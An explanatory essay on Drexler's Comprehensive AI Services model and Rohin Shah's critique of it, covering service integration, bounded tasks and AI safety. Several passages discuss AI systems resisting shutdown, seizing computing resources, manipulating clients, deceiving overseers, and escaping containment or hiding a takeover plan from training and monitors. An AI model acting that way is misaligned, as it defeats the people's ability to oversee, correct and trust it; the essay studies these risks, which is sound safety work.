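# Rohin Shah's summary and critique of Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

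## The report, Shah's post and the future they describe

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could come to outperform people at every task without anyone first building a single all-purpose machine. Eric Drexler presented it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (January 2019), a 210-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. The same month, Rohin Shah summarised the model and raised two objections to it in a post, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. The Center for AI Safety, an unrelated organisation, is also abbreviated CAIS.

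Drexler was a Senior Research Fellow at FHI and had come to AI from nanotechnology. According to the effective altruism movement's profile *Eric Drexler*, he was best known for the idea of machines that build materials by guiding individual molecules into place. His colleague Nick Bostrom had written the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gave the general public its picture of dangerous AI. Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. He also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on making AI systems do what people want. He now works on safety at Google DeepMind, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*.

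The report began as a series of Google Docs that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to arguments among AI safety researchers. He calls these drafts widely read, but Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in those arguments, commented under Shah's post that the draft had circulated semi-privately. Dai said he had answered it in several posts without citing it because Drexler apparently did not want its existence known.

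The finished report is still organized like its drafts, with forty overlapping sections, nearly all titled with a full sentence. Drexler admits he made only a modest effort to make the terms consistent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) complained that "all of its claims start sounding the same after a while". Shah had so much trouble understanding the report that he had read it three or four times by the time he wrote his summary.

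Shah covered the report twice. For issue 40 of the newsletter, he copied three paragraphs from the post, on how researchers produce a service, what a service is, and how automated research speeds itself up. He told readers that he had left out the implications and critiques. Subscribers who read only the newsletter missed the step that makes a collection of narrow tools generally intelligent. They also missed his two objections: that one integrated system, trained as a single opaque whole, would eventually beat separate services at most tasks, and that Drexler does not address systems that plan or learn while in use.

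### The AGI agent

Drexler wrote against the picture of advanced AI as an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single system that can learn or do any task and that pursues a long-term goal of its own. This picture goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually imagined a single system that rewrites itself until it is far more powerful than anything around it and then acts on the world.

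Such an agent can be dangerous even if its goal isn't malicious. Gaining money and computing power and preventing people from switching it off would help it achieve almost any long-term goal. Researchers call such aims convergent instrumental subgoals, and much of the classic worry about AI concerns an agent that pursues them against human resistance.

Drexler objects partly to where this picture came from. In a 2018 London talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he recalled that people began theorising about advanced AI when they had very little AI to study. They started from the intelligent systems they knew, human beings, and abstracted heavily until they had a rational agent that maximises a utility function (a numerical score over possible outcomes). This removed human psychology, but Drexler argues in the report that theorists kept some assumptions from biology. They still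 assumed that an AI exists as an individual, learns from its own experience, develops by modifying itself, runs continuously and pursues aims in the wider world. Little of this described the AI products of the time. Developers pooled data from many users, trained a model centrally and released it as fixed software.

### From one service to general intelligence

Drexler starts instead from how people make AI systems. In Shah's account, researchers choose a problem and define a search space, the set of candidate solutions they will consider. They then formulate an objective, which measures how good each candidate is, and run an optimisation technique that searches the space for a high-scoring candidate. For a translation system, the search space might be every possible setting of a neural network's parameters, and the objective might be how closely the system's output matches human translations.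 The technique would be a training algorithm that adjusts the parameters a little at a time.

The product is a service, an AI system that, in Shah's definition, "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A game-playing program that learns by trial and error counts if it plays in episodes that end. A self-driving car also counts. Drexler accepts that the car is an agent, since it plans and acts, but its job is limited. In his model, such agents are among the products of AI development and do not drive the process.

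Shah's definition is a little stricter than Drexler's because it makes boundedness a requirement. The words about bounds come from the conclusions to the report's overview, where Drexler calls such bounds typical of services. The section that introduces the concept defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The safety argument depends on whether the systems people build will stay within Shah's definition, but a reader of the post could easily conclude that services are harmless by definition.

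Drexler assumes that advances in AI will allow people to automate every human task, piece by piece. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so it follows that people will be able to automate all of AI research. The argument does not establish when people will automate these tasks or in what order.

Drexler had some early evidence. By 2017 researchers were using automated search to find better network designs and training algorithms. In the London talk he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings developers fix before training starts, would require human judgment. DeepMind then published a paper in which an automated method chose them better than people did. Drexler acknowledged that people still had to define the search spaces, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to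 come".

Once services do part of the research, their improvements speed up further research. Suppose that one service searches for network designs and finds one that trains in half the time. Developers use the design in the next translation service and in the next version of the design-searching service, which can then try twice as many candidates for the same money. Other services improve chips, benchmarks and training methods, and each gain makes the others easier to achieve. Shah calls this recursive technological improvement. It differs from the self-improvement in the classic picture because no system rewrites itself. In Drexler's phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". Both think the process could be fast enough to amount to an intelligence explosion, which on Drexler's model would come before any powerful AGI agent.

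A large set of specialised services could still leave some tasks uncovered. In Drexler's model, creating a new service is itself a task that a service can perform, so when the existing services cannot meet a request, a new one can be made. The collection is generally intelligent in the sense that it can do everything, though no single service can. Drexler told his London audience that the "C" in CAIS plays the role of the "G" in AGI. He used "comprehensive" to describe a direction of development, in which services cover more tasks with greater skill, and he apologised for having no better word for this than "asymptotic".

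### Two examples

Translation is Drexler's favourite illustration. He describes a translation system as a function of type string → string, because it takes in text and returns text. To translate superbly, it would need enormous knowledge, including chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook and some grasp of why people behave as they do to translate a novel. Google's systems were already moving in this direction. One of them handled twelve language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than a single-pair model had used, and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning also ended up close together in its internal representations, whatever the language. Drexler took this as a sign that the system encoded meaning in a form largely independent of any one language.

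Such a system could know more about the world than any scholar and still only translate. It would be superintelligent in Shah's sense, meaning extremely competent at its assigned task, and it would not have to learn anything while doing it. Drexler thinks his readers' idea of advanced AI should allow for systems that combine vast knowledge with a narrow task.

Translation is a convenient example, though, because, unlike managing a company, it ends when the text is produced, and its quality does not depend on what happens afterwards. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and he warns that the same broad understanding, applied to unlimited profit-seeking by autonomous corporations, could create enormous risks.

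Genome editing, which Shah brought up in the comments, is an example of a task with no existing service. Suppose that a plant-breeding laboratory wants a system that proposes edits to make a wheat variety resist a fungus. The development steps in Drexler's report suggest roughly what would happen. A conversational service interprets the request and asks which variety to edit, what the budget is, and which side effects the breeders would refuse to accept. A design service then looks for existing parts, perhaps one service that reads the scientific literature and another that predicts how proteins fold. If nothing predicts the effect of an edit on wheat, a training service builds that part from data. Other services test the result and try to make it fail. After release, the system sends back reports of its mistakes, and the developers use them for the next version. The service-creating service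 produces this system without becoming able to edit genomes itself.

CAIS is weakest where it depends on services that nobody yet knows how to build. Wei Dai pressed Shah on one example, a service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little historical data to train it on, and a narrow system would probably miss whatever was new about the situation. A general-purpose reasoner might be able to do it, but it could also replace many of the separate services, so the world would no longer look like CAIS. Asked whether he knew how to implement such a service, Shah replied "Not really." He treated CAIS as an extrapolation from AI's record of taking on more and more complex tasks, which he thought would probably continue one domain at a time. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but it doesn't explain how the hardest services would be built.

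### The place of people

If AI services improve AI at machine speed, requiring a person to approve every step would slow the process. Drexler proposes separating basic research from applications. Basic research produces algorithms and training methods, which have no direct effect on the outside world, so this research can run without human participation at each step. People would still guide it by setting objectives and judging results, and would monitor it for signs of trouble, but they can do both without slowing it.

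In deployed applications, however, both men expect humans to stay involved because their involvement is useful. A design service that never consults its customers, for example, produces bad designs. AI would probably make fast tactical decisions, such as those in battle. But Drexler thinks people have little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and there is time to evaluate advice. His example in the talk was a military commander who asks for plans with different trade-offs between the effect on opposing forces, civilian deaths and international opinion, and then chooses among them.

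A person who chooses among options can still be manipulated by the person or system that drew them up. Drexler proposes changing the training objective to prevent this. Let *V* be the value of the outcome if the client follows a piece of advice, and *p* the probability that the client follows it. If developers train an adviser to produce results, they are in effect rewarding *p* × *V* (counting ignored advice as worth nothing), and the adviser can raise its score by becoming more persuasive. If they reward *V* alone, being more persuasive does not raise the score. The algebra is sound, but developers have to want to use the second objective. Drexler concedes that competition will often favour systems that manipulate people's choices, and says that it already does. The prediction that humans will control strategy therefore depends on what decision-makers and companies will want, and the technology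 does not guarantee it.

### Safety practices, and risks missing from the post

Drexler's main safety claims are that dangerous subgoals are of little use to a service with a bounded task, that people can inspect the channels between the parts of a modular system, and that advanced services could help contain any AGI agent built later. Shah did not think this made safety automatic, and he wanted safety researchers to work out and document the best development practices.

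One safeguard is to check every plan against a model that predicts whether people would approve of it. Drexler describes how developers might build such a model from news, fiction, legal codes, advice columns and sitcoms, since so much writing consists of opinions about what other people do. Volunteers could then try to fool the model, and their successes would become new training data. An approval model can only evaluate consequences that a person or another system has predicted, so it would catch a monstrous plan more reliably than a well-meant plan with an unforeseen side effect.

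Shah also proposed red teaming, in which services attack other services before release, and monitoring which services a system calls on. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery, but a request for help synthesising nerve poisons would set off an alarm. Adversarial checks work only if the checkers are independent of what they check. Drexler would therefore use many critics with different training and information, so that any one of them could expose a deception.

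Shah names only two dangers in his post: a single wrong action by a system with a large impact, and a collection of services that begins to behave like an agent. Drexler shares the second worry, and he adds several others in section 14 of the report. Advanced services could help people build dangerous AGI agents, with risks that he calls catastrophic or even existential. They could also strengthen criminals and other bad actors, or disrupt employment, privacy and military security without anyone intending harm. They could supply products that people welcome but that harm them, as addictive games already do. He also thinks it possible, even likely, that somebody will deliberately build an adaptive system with an open-ended goal such as making money.

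Shah had warned readers that he was concentrating on the earlier chapters, so much of this reflects what he chose to cover. His statement that CAIS "suggests that we will not have AGI agents" is harder to excuse. Drexler considers AGI agents unnecessary, but in section 12 he says that people will probably build them anyway "unless actively prevented", because so many want to. He also writes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. The report in part recommends staying on the services path, which would have little point if people were certain to do so anyway.

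Dai thought that even the report underrated one class of risk. In the preface, Drexler suggests that the problem of what AI systems might choose to do is fairly tractable, and he focuses on what people might choose to do with them. Dai objected that AI can also make human judgment worse, for example by changing people's circumstances faster than their values can adapt, and that Drexler gave such problems three short paragraphs. A developer could read the report and conclude that someone else was responsible for the consequences. Shah was more hopeful and suggested building services to look for these problems, which again raises Dai's question of how anyone would build them.

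### Shah's verdict

In the newsletter, Shah wrote that he broadly agreed with the general view, with a few nitpicks, and that it had been informing his own views for a long time. He was less sure how to act on it. Accepting CAIS did not obviously change which research was worth doing, because methods for teaching AI systems what people want looked just as useful for specifying the job of a single service as for an all-purpose agent. The editors of LessWrong curated the post. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the curation notice, disagreed with large parts of the report but called Shah's post the best summary and commentary then available.

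About two years later, Shah reviewed his own post. He placed CAIS among the top 20 things the field of AI alignment had produced, and said he often used Drexler's distinction between learning (a system's capacity to acquire a skill) and competence (its possession of one). He also thought the single all-purpose AGI that Drexler criticized was "a bit of a strawman", though still worth arguing against, and often found it hard to tell exactly what the report was claiming. He stood by both of his objections, and held the one about systems that plan or learn while in use more firmly than before.

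## Would one integrated system outperform many separate services?

Drexler's safety case depends on separate services being commercially competitive. If developers can make much better products by merging services into one opaque system, they will probably do so, and people will lose the ability to inspect the channels between them. Drexler thought developers would have little reason to merge services, but Shah thought they eventually would for most tasks.

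### Drexler's case for separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that customers value an AI system for doing a particular job, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that none of these jobs needs every ability an AI system could have. When a job needs a new ability, the service that creates other services can supply it. Curiosity may still lead people to build AGI agents, but Drexler doesn't think economic or military competition gives them a reason to.

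Drexler's main analogy is to companies, which do things no individual could, largely by dividing the work. Adam Smith saw this advantage even in making pins. A chemical manufacturer needs experts in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. They can train at the same time because their subjects hardly depend on each other, and on an ordinary day the chemist needs little from the accountant. Someone has to coordinate them, but needs only a small part of their knowledge to do it. Drexler infers that a single system doing all this work would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

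He also gave an example from machine learning, a translation network that Noam Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017. It contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that selected several of them for each fragment of a sentence. The experts all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. This supports Drexler on specialisation but not on separate services, because the experts learned their roles inside one jointly trained network and nobody had assigned them tasks that a person could check.

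A large collection of services also needs some way to find the right one for each request. Drexler suggests representing requests and services as vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that similar things lie close together. If *q* is the vector for a request and *k* the vector for a service, a common measure of closeness is their cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖)

The system computes this score for each service and picks the service with the highest. For a request at (0.8, 0.6), a service at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and one at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the first gets the job. Real systems use tens to thousands of dimensions. Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a task for which a person or a service must still build a system. The search was already practical. One algorithm could find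 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and Alibaba used it to recommend products. A wrong product recommendation does little harm, but a request for a bridge design needs a closer match.

Drexler thinks an AGI agent looks simpler than a collection of services only because its parts are hidden. It would still need the equivalent of all those services, plus something to coordinate them. He adds that CAIS covers every task by definition, so anyone who thinks an agent could offer services beyond it has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. This doesn't settle which kind of system would do a given task better or more cheaply.

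Drexler expected the challenge to separate services to come from end-to-end training, which trains one system directly from raw input to final output instead of joining separately built stages. He granted that it had produced startling advances, but asked what inputs and objective could be used to train a single system to hold a witty conversation, drive a car and do AI research. Researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. He also thought that training for one application leaves gaps in a system's knowledge. A driving system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, which is common on playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour, trained on many settings, could supply the missing knowledge.

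### The end-to-end objection

Shah drew the opposite conclusion from the same advances. In his summary, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he wrote that systems trained end to end work better than structured ones when such training is possible. This had happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single system to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

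An example in Drexler's report supports Shah's argument. Drexler cites Deep Speech 2 to estimate how much computing power human-level tasks need. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu trained this speech recogniser end to end, and it could match or exceed human accuracy in transcribing English and Mandarin.

Such systems do well partly because dividing a task into separate stages can lose information. Suppose a call centre uses one service to transcribe calls and another to judge from the transcript whether the caller is angry. The transcript leaves out tone of voice. Developers could add labels for tone and long pauses, but they would have to think of each label themselves. If they instead train both stages together on the final judgement, the training algorithm adjusts the first stage to pass on whatever helps the second, including cues nobody thought to label.

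The longer history of AI fits both halves of Shah's view. According to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a Stanford study, the founders of the field tried to build general-purpose methods in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s, expert systems, which were programs containing hand-coded specialised knowledge, easily surpassed those methods. In the 2010s, more data and faster processors let deep learning overtake the specialised methods.

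But this record is weaker evidence against Drexler than it looks, because the systems that lost in the 2010s were mostly ones that people had tuned by hand. Drexler's services are themselves products of machine learning, and he was happy for developers to train any one of them end to end. Shah needed to show that the boundary between two *learned* services would disappear as the boundary between hand-built stages had.

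### The e-mails

Shah and Drexler discussed this question by e-mail after the post appeared, and Shah published an edited selection in the comments. Drexler began with the "widespread intuition" that AGI agents would be more integrated, flexible or efficient than comparable services. He attributed it to "an illusion of simplicity" that comes from hiding the mechanism in an opaque box. Shah agreed that the opaque box had this effect. But he thought people could enter a new domain and quickly perform well in it, which current machine learning could not do, and he didn't understand how people did it. He also stopped using the term "monolithic AGI agent" and asked instead whether AI systems would be opaque and well integrated. This was a better question because an integrated system might lack long-term goals of its own.

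On end-to-end training, Drexler replied that a broad set of tasks has many different inputs and outputs, so there is no single pair of ends to train between. He thought people had generalised from narrow systems, whose parts form a chain. A broad system would look more like a wide network, in which many tasks draw on the same well-focused skills. Modularity would make the system more flexible, because a skill learned for one purpose would be available for others. Good behaviour learned with the skill could also transfer.

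Shah called this the main crux and narrowed his claim to performance on a particular task. Given enough computing power, data and model size, he wrote, an opaque, unstructured system will outperform a transparent collection of services on any such task. He conceded that the structured system would generalise better to situations unlike its training data, making it more robust, more flexible and better at transferring skills.

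That is a large concession, because much valuable work involves situations unlike the training data. A company choosing a system for a power station might well give up some average performance for robustness. Shah's claim also leaves out cost, and "enough" computing power could be more than a customer will pay for. But the concession matters less as training data grows to cover more of the situations a system will face, and Shah expected that growth.

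They also disagreed about why human organisations divide their work. Drexler expected few direct links between organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning because of the nature of the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that people split up large tasks because their brains are too small to do anything else, but he said he didn't know how to argue the point further. A commenter called lemonhope proposed training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their internal layers, and seeing how strong the connections become. If nothing in the game-playing network helps with Greek, training should leave the connections weak. However, weak connections between that pair would be little evidence about chemistry and biology, and developers would be most tempted to merge services that do related work.

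### What integration would cost

Drexler's last point in the e-mails was that whatever mechanism integrates skills inside an opaque agent should also work for services. Services could exchange vectors that people can't read, and developers could jointly train services that often work on the same tasks. This is a strong argument about performance, but it gives up part of his case on safety. Shah replied that the more developers integrate the services, the more opaque the whole system becomes, until the safety advantages of CAIS no longer apply.

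Integrating services could make them harder to check. Suppose a lending company uses one service to read loan applications and pass three numbers, for income, debt and missed payments, to a second service that decides. Even if neither service is transparent, an auditor can see that the second never received the applicant's name or neighbourhood, and can test it on invented applicants. Now suppose the company trains the two together, and the first service passes on a thousand numbers that people can't interpret. The decisions may improve, but the auditor can no longer rule out that those numbers encode the applicant's name just by looking at them. Testing the second service alone also becomes harder, because nobody knows how to write a realistic input for it. If the company trains a fraud checker together with them, the checker may come to share their mistakes.

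A system can move towards this by small steps, as a commenter called jvmncs pointed out. In his example, a keyboard's autocorrect, a translation service and several text classifiers all use one language model. Each would work better if its errors could help improve the model they share. Write θ for the adjustable settings of the shared model, φᵢ for those of application *i*, and *L*ᵢ for that application's error. Joint training then minimises

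*L*₁(θ, φ₁) + *L*₂(θ, φ₂) + … + *L*ₙ(θ, φₙ)

Every term contains θ, so a mistake in autocorrect can change the representation that the translator uses. The applications remain separate products with their own names and customers, but they share the part that does most of the computation. jvmncs concluded that there is a spectrum between modular services and a system trained end to end. Shah broadly agreed and said the main problem would be opacity, because the shared representation would become harder for people to interpret as it fit the services better.

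Another commenter raised the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that "tool" AIs, which only answer or advise, tend to become agents. As Shah remembered it, agents win because they can optimise things that tools cannot, such as their own thinking. Shah replied that services in CAIS get this benefit too, because other services constantly improve them. He still sided with Gwern against Drexler, but his reason was that he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

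### A moving frontier

In his later review of the post, Shah revised his objection and no longer predicted that one approach would win overall. He argued that each task has a threshold of data, model size and computing power above which an integrated system trained end to end does better on the kind of data it trained on. Below that threshold, a structured system usually does better. Harder tasks have higher thresholds, so as resources grow, integrated systems take over one task after another, while people use structured systems to attempt tasks that were previously out of reach. Shah expected this to continue until AI was a little beyond human level, and made no prediction after that.

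The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the idea. They are scores out of 100.

| Task | Kind of system | Low compute | Medium compute | High compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translating a manual | Separate services | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| Translating a manual | One integrated system | 40 | 80 | 95 |
| Designing a bridge | Separate services | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Designing a bridge | One integrated system | 5 | 25 | 75 |

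With medium compute, the integrated system already outperforms separate services at translation, but an engineering firm would still use separate services for its bridge. With high compute, the firm would switch to the integrated system. By then, somebody might be combining several integrated systems to manage the whole construction project, which neither approach could do before. An observer at any of the three stages would see structured systems doing the most ambitious work and could easily conclude that Drexler was right.

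This version explains more than the original but is harder to refute. Whenever a modular system wins, Shah can answer that the threshold has not been reached yet. A useful test would track one task for years, using the same measure of success, to see whether the modular system loses its lead as resources grow. The restatement also makes the prospects for inspection worse, because separate services would do the newest work, where people have the least experience, and opaque systems would replace them as each kind of work became routine and widespread.

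### What language models changed

Drexler asked what it would mean to train one system on everything, and the answer came from large language models. OpenAI published an early one, GPT-2, a month after his report. These models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and since people write about chemistry, law and programming, that single objective gives a model practice in all of them. Developers did not need to find a separate input and objective for each skill before training.

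Drexler acknowledged much of this when he reviewed the report in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and he now saw that one general technology could provide many services. In section 13, he had argued that a general agent would be more complex than CAIS. He wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", because they showed how a single system could have broad abilities.

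Drexler conceded less about specialisation. He wrote that "generality facilitates specialization": developers were adapting general models to particular jobs with further training and instructions, which made them cheaper, more reliable and better at those jobs. On section 38, about the division of labour, he accepted that one model could now have diverse abilities, but pointed out that people were using such models in chains of tools and alongside other kinds of models. He expected the best general-purpose language systems to use several models even for work that was mainly about language. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than equally capable systems of task-focused agents.

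This defence changes what specialisation means. In the report, a broad system gets its breadth from many narrower parts, whereas in the 2023 review developers start with one large training run and then narrow the resulting model. A law firm's assistant and a hospital's assistant may then be separate services to their users but run on nearly the same network. Drexler can fairly say that customers still buy services, but Shah's objection was about how developers would get the best performance. On breadth of knowledge, the evidence from the language models supports Shah.

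Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, also argued in 2023 that CAIS needed an update but that its core might still be right. He credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unified entity. A commenter objected that the millions were copies with the same memories and largely the same values, and that the field had produced "three big labs with three big foundation models" instead of the modular economy Drexler described. Barnett accepted that the copying counted significantly against Drexler, but denied that it made GPT-4 a unified entity, because its copies were not coordinating to achieve anything. He also expected pressure to specialise, because companies divide up work even though a human assistant can be good at many things. The commenter said that millions of differently trained versions, owned by different companies, would look somewhat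 like Drexler's forecast, but saw no sign of them among the largest models.

Both had a point, because a system can be modular in one way and integrated in another. Developers now often run teams of agents in which one copy of a model plans, others carry out parts of the plan, and another checks the results. The copies are separate and exchange messages, but each has all the model's abilities. If they communicate only in ordinary text, and each starts with nothing but the text it receives, people can still read the messages and limit the information each copy has, much as Drexler wanted. A copy is less useful as a checker, since copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant reported that GPT-4 could spot its own rule-breaking when a fresh session examined the output, but still recommended using a model from a different developer.

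A team of AI agents that beats a single agent is not necessarily evidence for Drexler's view. If the team's members are all copies of one model, the result shows that dividing the work helps, but it doesn't show whether separately trained specialists would do better than one general model. The team may also have won because it used more computing power. A fair comparison would give both sides the same computing power and test a team of specialised models as well as a team of copies. It would also score familiar and unfamiliar problems separately, because Shah claimed an advantage for integration only on familiar ones.

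## Does a bounded task keep an AI system from dangerous planning?

Merging services would make them harder to inspect, but Shah didn't think it would necessarily turn them into AGI agents. An opaque system might still be specialised for a bounded task and never search broadly for long-term plans. He told Wei Dai that this was a reasonable prediction, and that he wasn't sure how much he and Drexler disagreed about it. He still worried about inner optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach some goal, which may not be the one their developers intended.

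### Why bounds might help

Suppose a translation service has one minute and one computer to translate a letter. Earning money next year or stopping people from switching it off tomorrow won't improve the translation. According to Shah's summary, *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that a service with a bounded task should lack the usual convergent instrumental subgoals for this reason. Shah makes an exception for subgoals that pay off before the task ends. A service with a whole day to solve a scheduling problem might gain by taking over other computers in the first hour, so a time limit alone doesn't rule out dangerous planning.

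Drexler asks for more than a time limit. In section 8 of his report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he expects optimisation to reduce risk when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and also charges for resources and unwanted effects. A simple version would be

score = value of the result − *a* × resources used − *b* × harm from side effects

where developers choose the positive numbers *a* and *b*. Taking over other computers now costs points. Drexler calls these conditions natural for AI services. That is plausible for resources, because computing costs money, but developers can't charge for side effects until they have some way to predict and measure them.

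He also argues that strong optimisation removes abilities the task doesn't need. A racing car, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. Shah applies this to thinking. If a system considers strange plans, such as breaking out of the computer it runs on, it will typically find none that work, so training will replace that kind of thinking with something more useful for the task.

A bounded task limits an AI system's abilities only if extra abilities would cost its developers more than they earn. Drexler predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, yet people now ask the same language model to translate a menu and suggest a route to the restaurant. Developers trained the model for so many uses that its broader abilities were worth the expense.

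The argument also uses Drexler's distinction between learning and competence. Developers can train a game-playing program with PPO, a common trial-and-error learning algorithm, and then switch the algorithm off. The program keeps its skills but learns no new ones. Drexler thinks that even curious, open-ended exploration during training can produce skills that developers then apply to bounded tasks. But he admits that human-like learning brings special risks, and mentions the chatbot XiaoIce, which was trained partly to make conversations as long as possible and was still learning while people used it.

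### Many rational services need not make one rational agent

Even if every service is harmless, the whole collection might behave like an AGI agent. Shah and Drexler reply with a result from decision theory, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It shows that an agent with suitably consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and *u*(*o*) is the value of that outcome. Drexler is happy to model a single service this way, because the theorem demands so little. A system that never acts satisfies it, and so does one that acts only once.

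A group of such services can easily have preferences that no utility function can represent. Suppose three planning services vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To represent those preferences, a utility function would have to give A a higher value than itself. Drexler adds that a client can ask one service to criticise another's proposal, which makes no sense if the two are a single agent.

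But a group can be dangerous without maximising anything. A company whose employees have conflicting aims can still poison a river. Conflict can even cause the harm, as when two countries' military services each react sensibly to the other and escalate into a war neither country wanted. The step therefore refutes only the claim that rational services must add up to one rational agent. Drexler doesn't claim that the services are therefore safe, since he too worries that a collection of them could begin to behave like an agent. He hopes that researchers would by then have seen many smaller failures and learned from them.

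### Learning and planning while in use

Shah himself objected that the argument about learning and competence applied to the wrong systems, because people worried about AI that learns or plans while in use. Some systems keep updating after release, and developers train others to learn quickly from new experience. He pointed out that even a system with fixed parameters can plan if it has external memory.

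Suppose an office assistant can write notes to a file. On Monday it asks a manager to approve a purchase, gets a refusal and writes down the reason. On Tuesday it reads the note and tries a different manager with a better argument. Its behaviour has changed even though its parameters haven't. Many language-model agents now work much like this, reasoning in text before they act and keeping notes.

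An AI system can plan while in use without being dangerous. One commenter gave the example of Google Maps, which searches for a new route on every trip but can plan around only the obstacles on its map. A general language model's plans can include a much wider range of actions, including persuading people and writing software.

In his review two years later, Shah connected his objection to inner optimisers. Developers may set a bounded objective, but training can produce a system that has a different goal and earns the same reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. A learned goal could also extend further into the future than the intended one. If a system has a goal for next year but does its job in every hour-long training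 episode, developers can't detect that goal from its scores.

Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which goals a system will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, write that agents often show unintended goal-directed behaviour outside their training conditions. The field lacked a principled account of how training history shapes this behaviour, so they trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

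### Must a system practise escaping?

Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, rejected the claim that a search for escape routes would usually find nothing. "The Box is FULL of Holes!", he wrote, and people have no idea how to recognise one. Another commenter, ESRogs, replied that the answer depends on how bounded the task is. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, could probably become far better than any human at Go without ever deciding to seize more computers. ESRogs thought it was harder to say how much less bounded a task could be before a system stopped focusing only on that task.

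Shah answered Hobson that competence requires experience. A system would have to try breaking out several times before it became good at it, and its first clumsy attempts wouldn't help with the task. Training would therefore discourage them. Suppose an attempt costs *c* points of wasted effort, succeeds with probability *q*, and gains *G* points if it succeeds. Training encourages attempts only if

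*q* × *G* > *c*

If *c* is 1 and *G* is 50, the system needs more than a 2% chance of success. Its chance might be far lower at first, so training would eliminate the behaviour before the system had any practice.

Hobson thought an algorithm so easily stuck would not be very intelligent or useful. He argued that people can notice that a good plan probably exists, work out the plan and execute it correctly the first time. He also cited AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that could play perfect chess after hearing only the rules. Shah replied that nobody had any idea how to build something like AIXI. Hobson agreed that small training steps from a harmless starting point probably wouldn't reach the most dangerous escapes, but he didn't want to rely on that.

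Shah then conceded that a collection of interacting services would probably notice an escape plan, but he expected some other service to prevent it from being used. That may well be a good safeguard, but it changes the argument. The original claim was that dangerous thinking would disappear because it was useless, while safety now depended on another service successfully blocking the plan.

His later review weakened the answer about practice too. He still agreed with Drexler that a system must learn about a domain before it can act competently there, but thought people might not notice it learning. A system that wanted to take over the world would make a plan, study whatever the plan required, and act once it was confident of success, rather than learn by trying and failing. If the plan involved a pandemic, it could learn genetics from textbooks. In terms of the inequality above, reading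 raises *q* before the first attempt, so there are no failures to penalize during training.

Some skills, such as laboratory work, are hard to learn from books, and a monitor might catch a system practising them. But a medical research service has good reasons to read about genetics, so monitoring what it reads would reveal little. Shah's answer in 2019 also relied on a view of machine learning that is now outdated. He told Dai that such systems seemed very good at learning tasks but very bad at learning to reason explicitly, and he thought of CAIS as a world where they never matched humans at explicit reasoning. Developers have since trained models to reason through unfamiliar problems in writing before they answer.

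### The plan maker and the plan executor

Dai asked why someone couldn't simply connect several services to make an AGI agent. Shah asked where the agent's long-term optimisation would come from. He imagined dividing a long task between a plan maker, which thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a plan executor, which takes an unfinished plan and carries out the next step. Both have bounded tasks, and he argued that together they would be generally intelligent but would not have convergent instrumental subgoals.

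Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. Suppose the plan maker compares ten-year plans and picks the one with the highest value of

*P*(nobody has cancer in ten years | plan)

A plan that kills everyone scores 1, the highest possible value. It might begin by raising money and deceiving anyone likely to interfere. The plan maker finishes within its hour and the executor spends perhaps a minute on each step, yet the plan runs for a decade, because a limit on thinking time doesn't limit how far ahead a system plans. Dai granted that a person could read the plan and reject it, but he was imagining a developer in a hurry who had removed that check and had the planner write its plans directly for machines.

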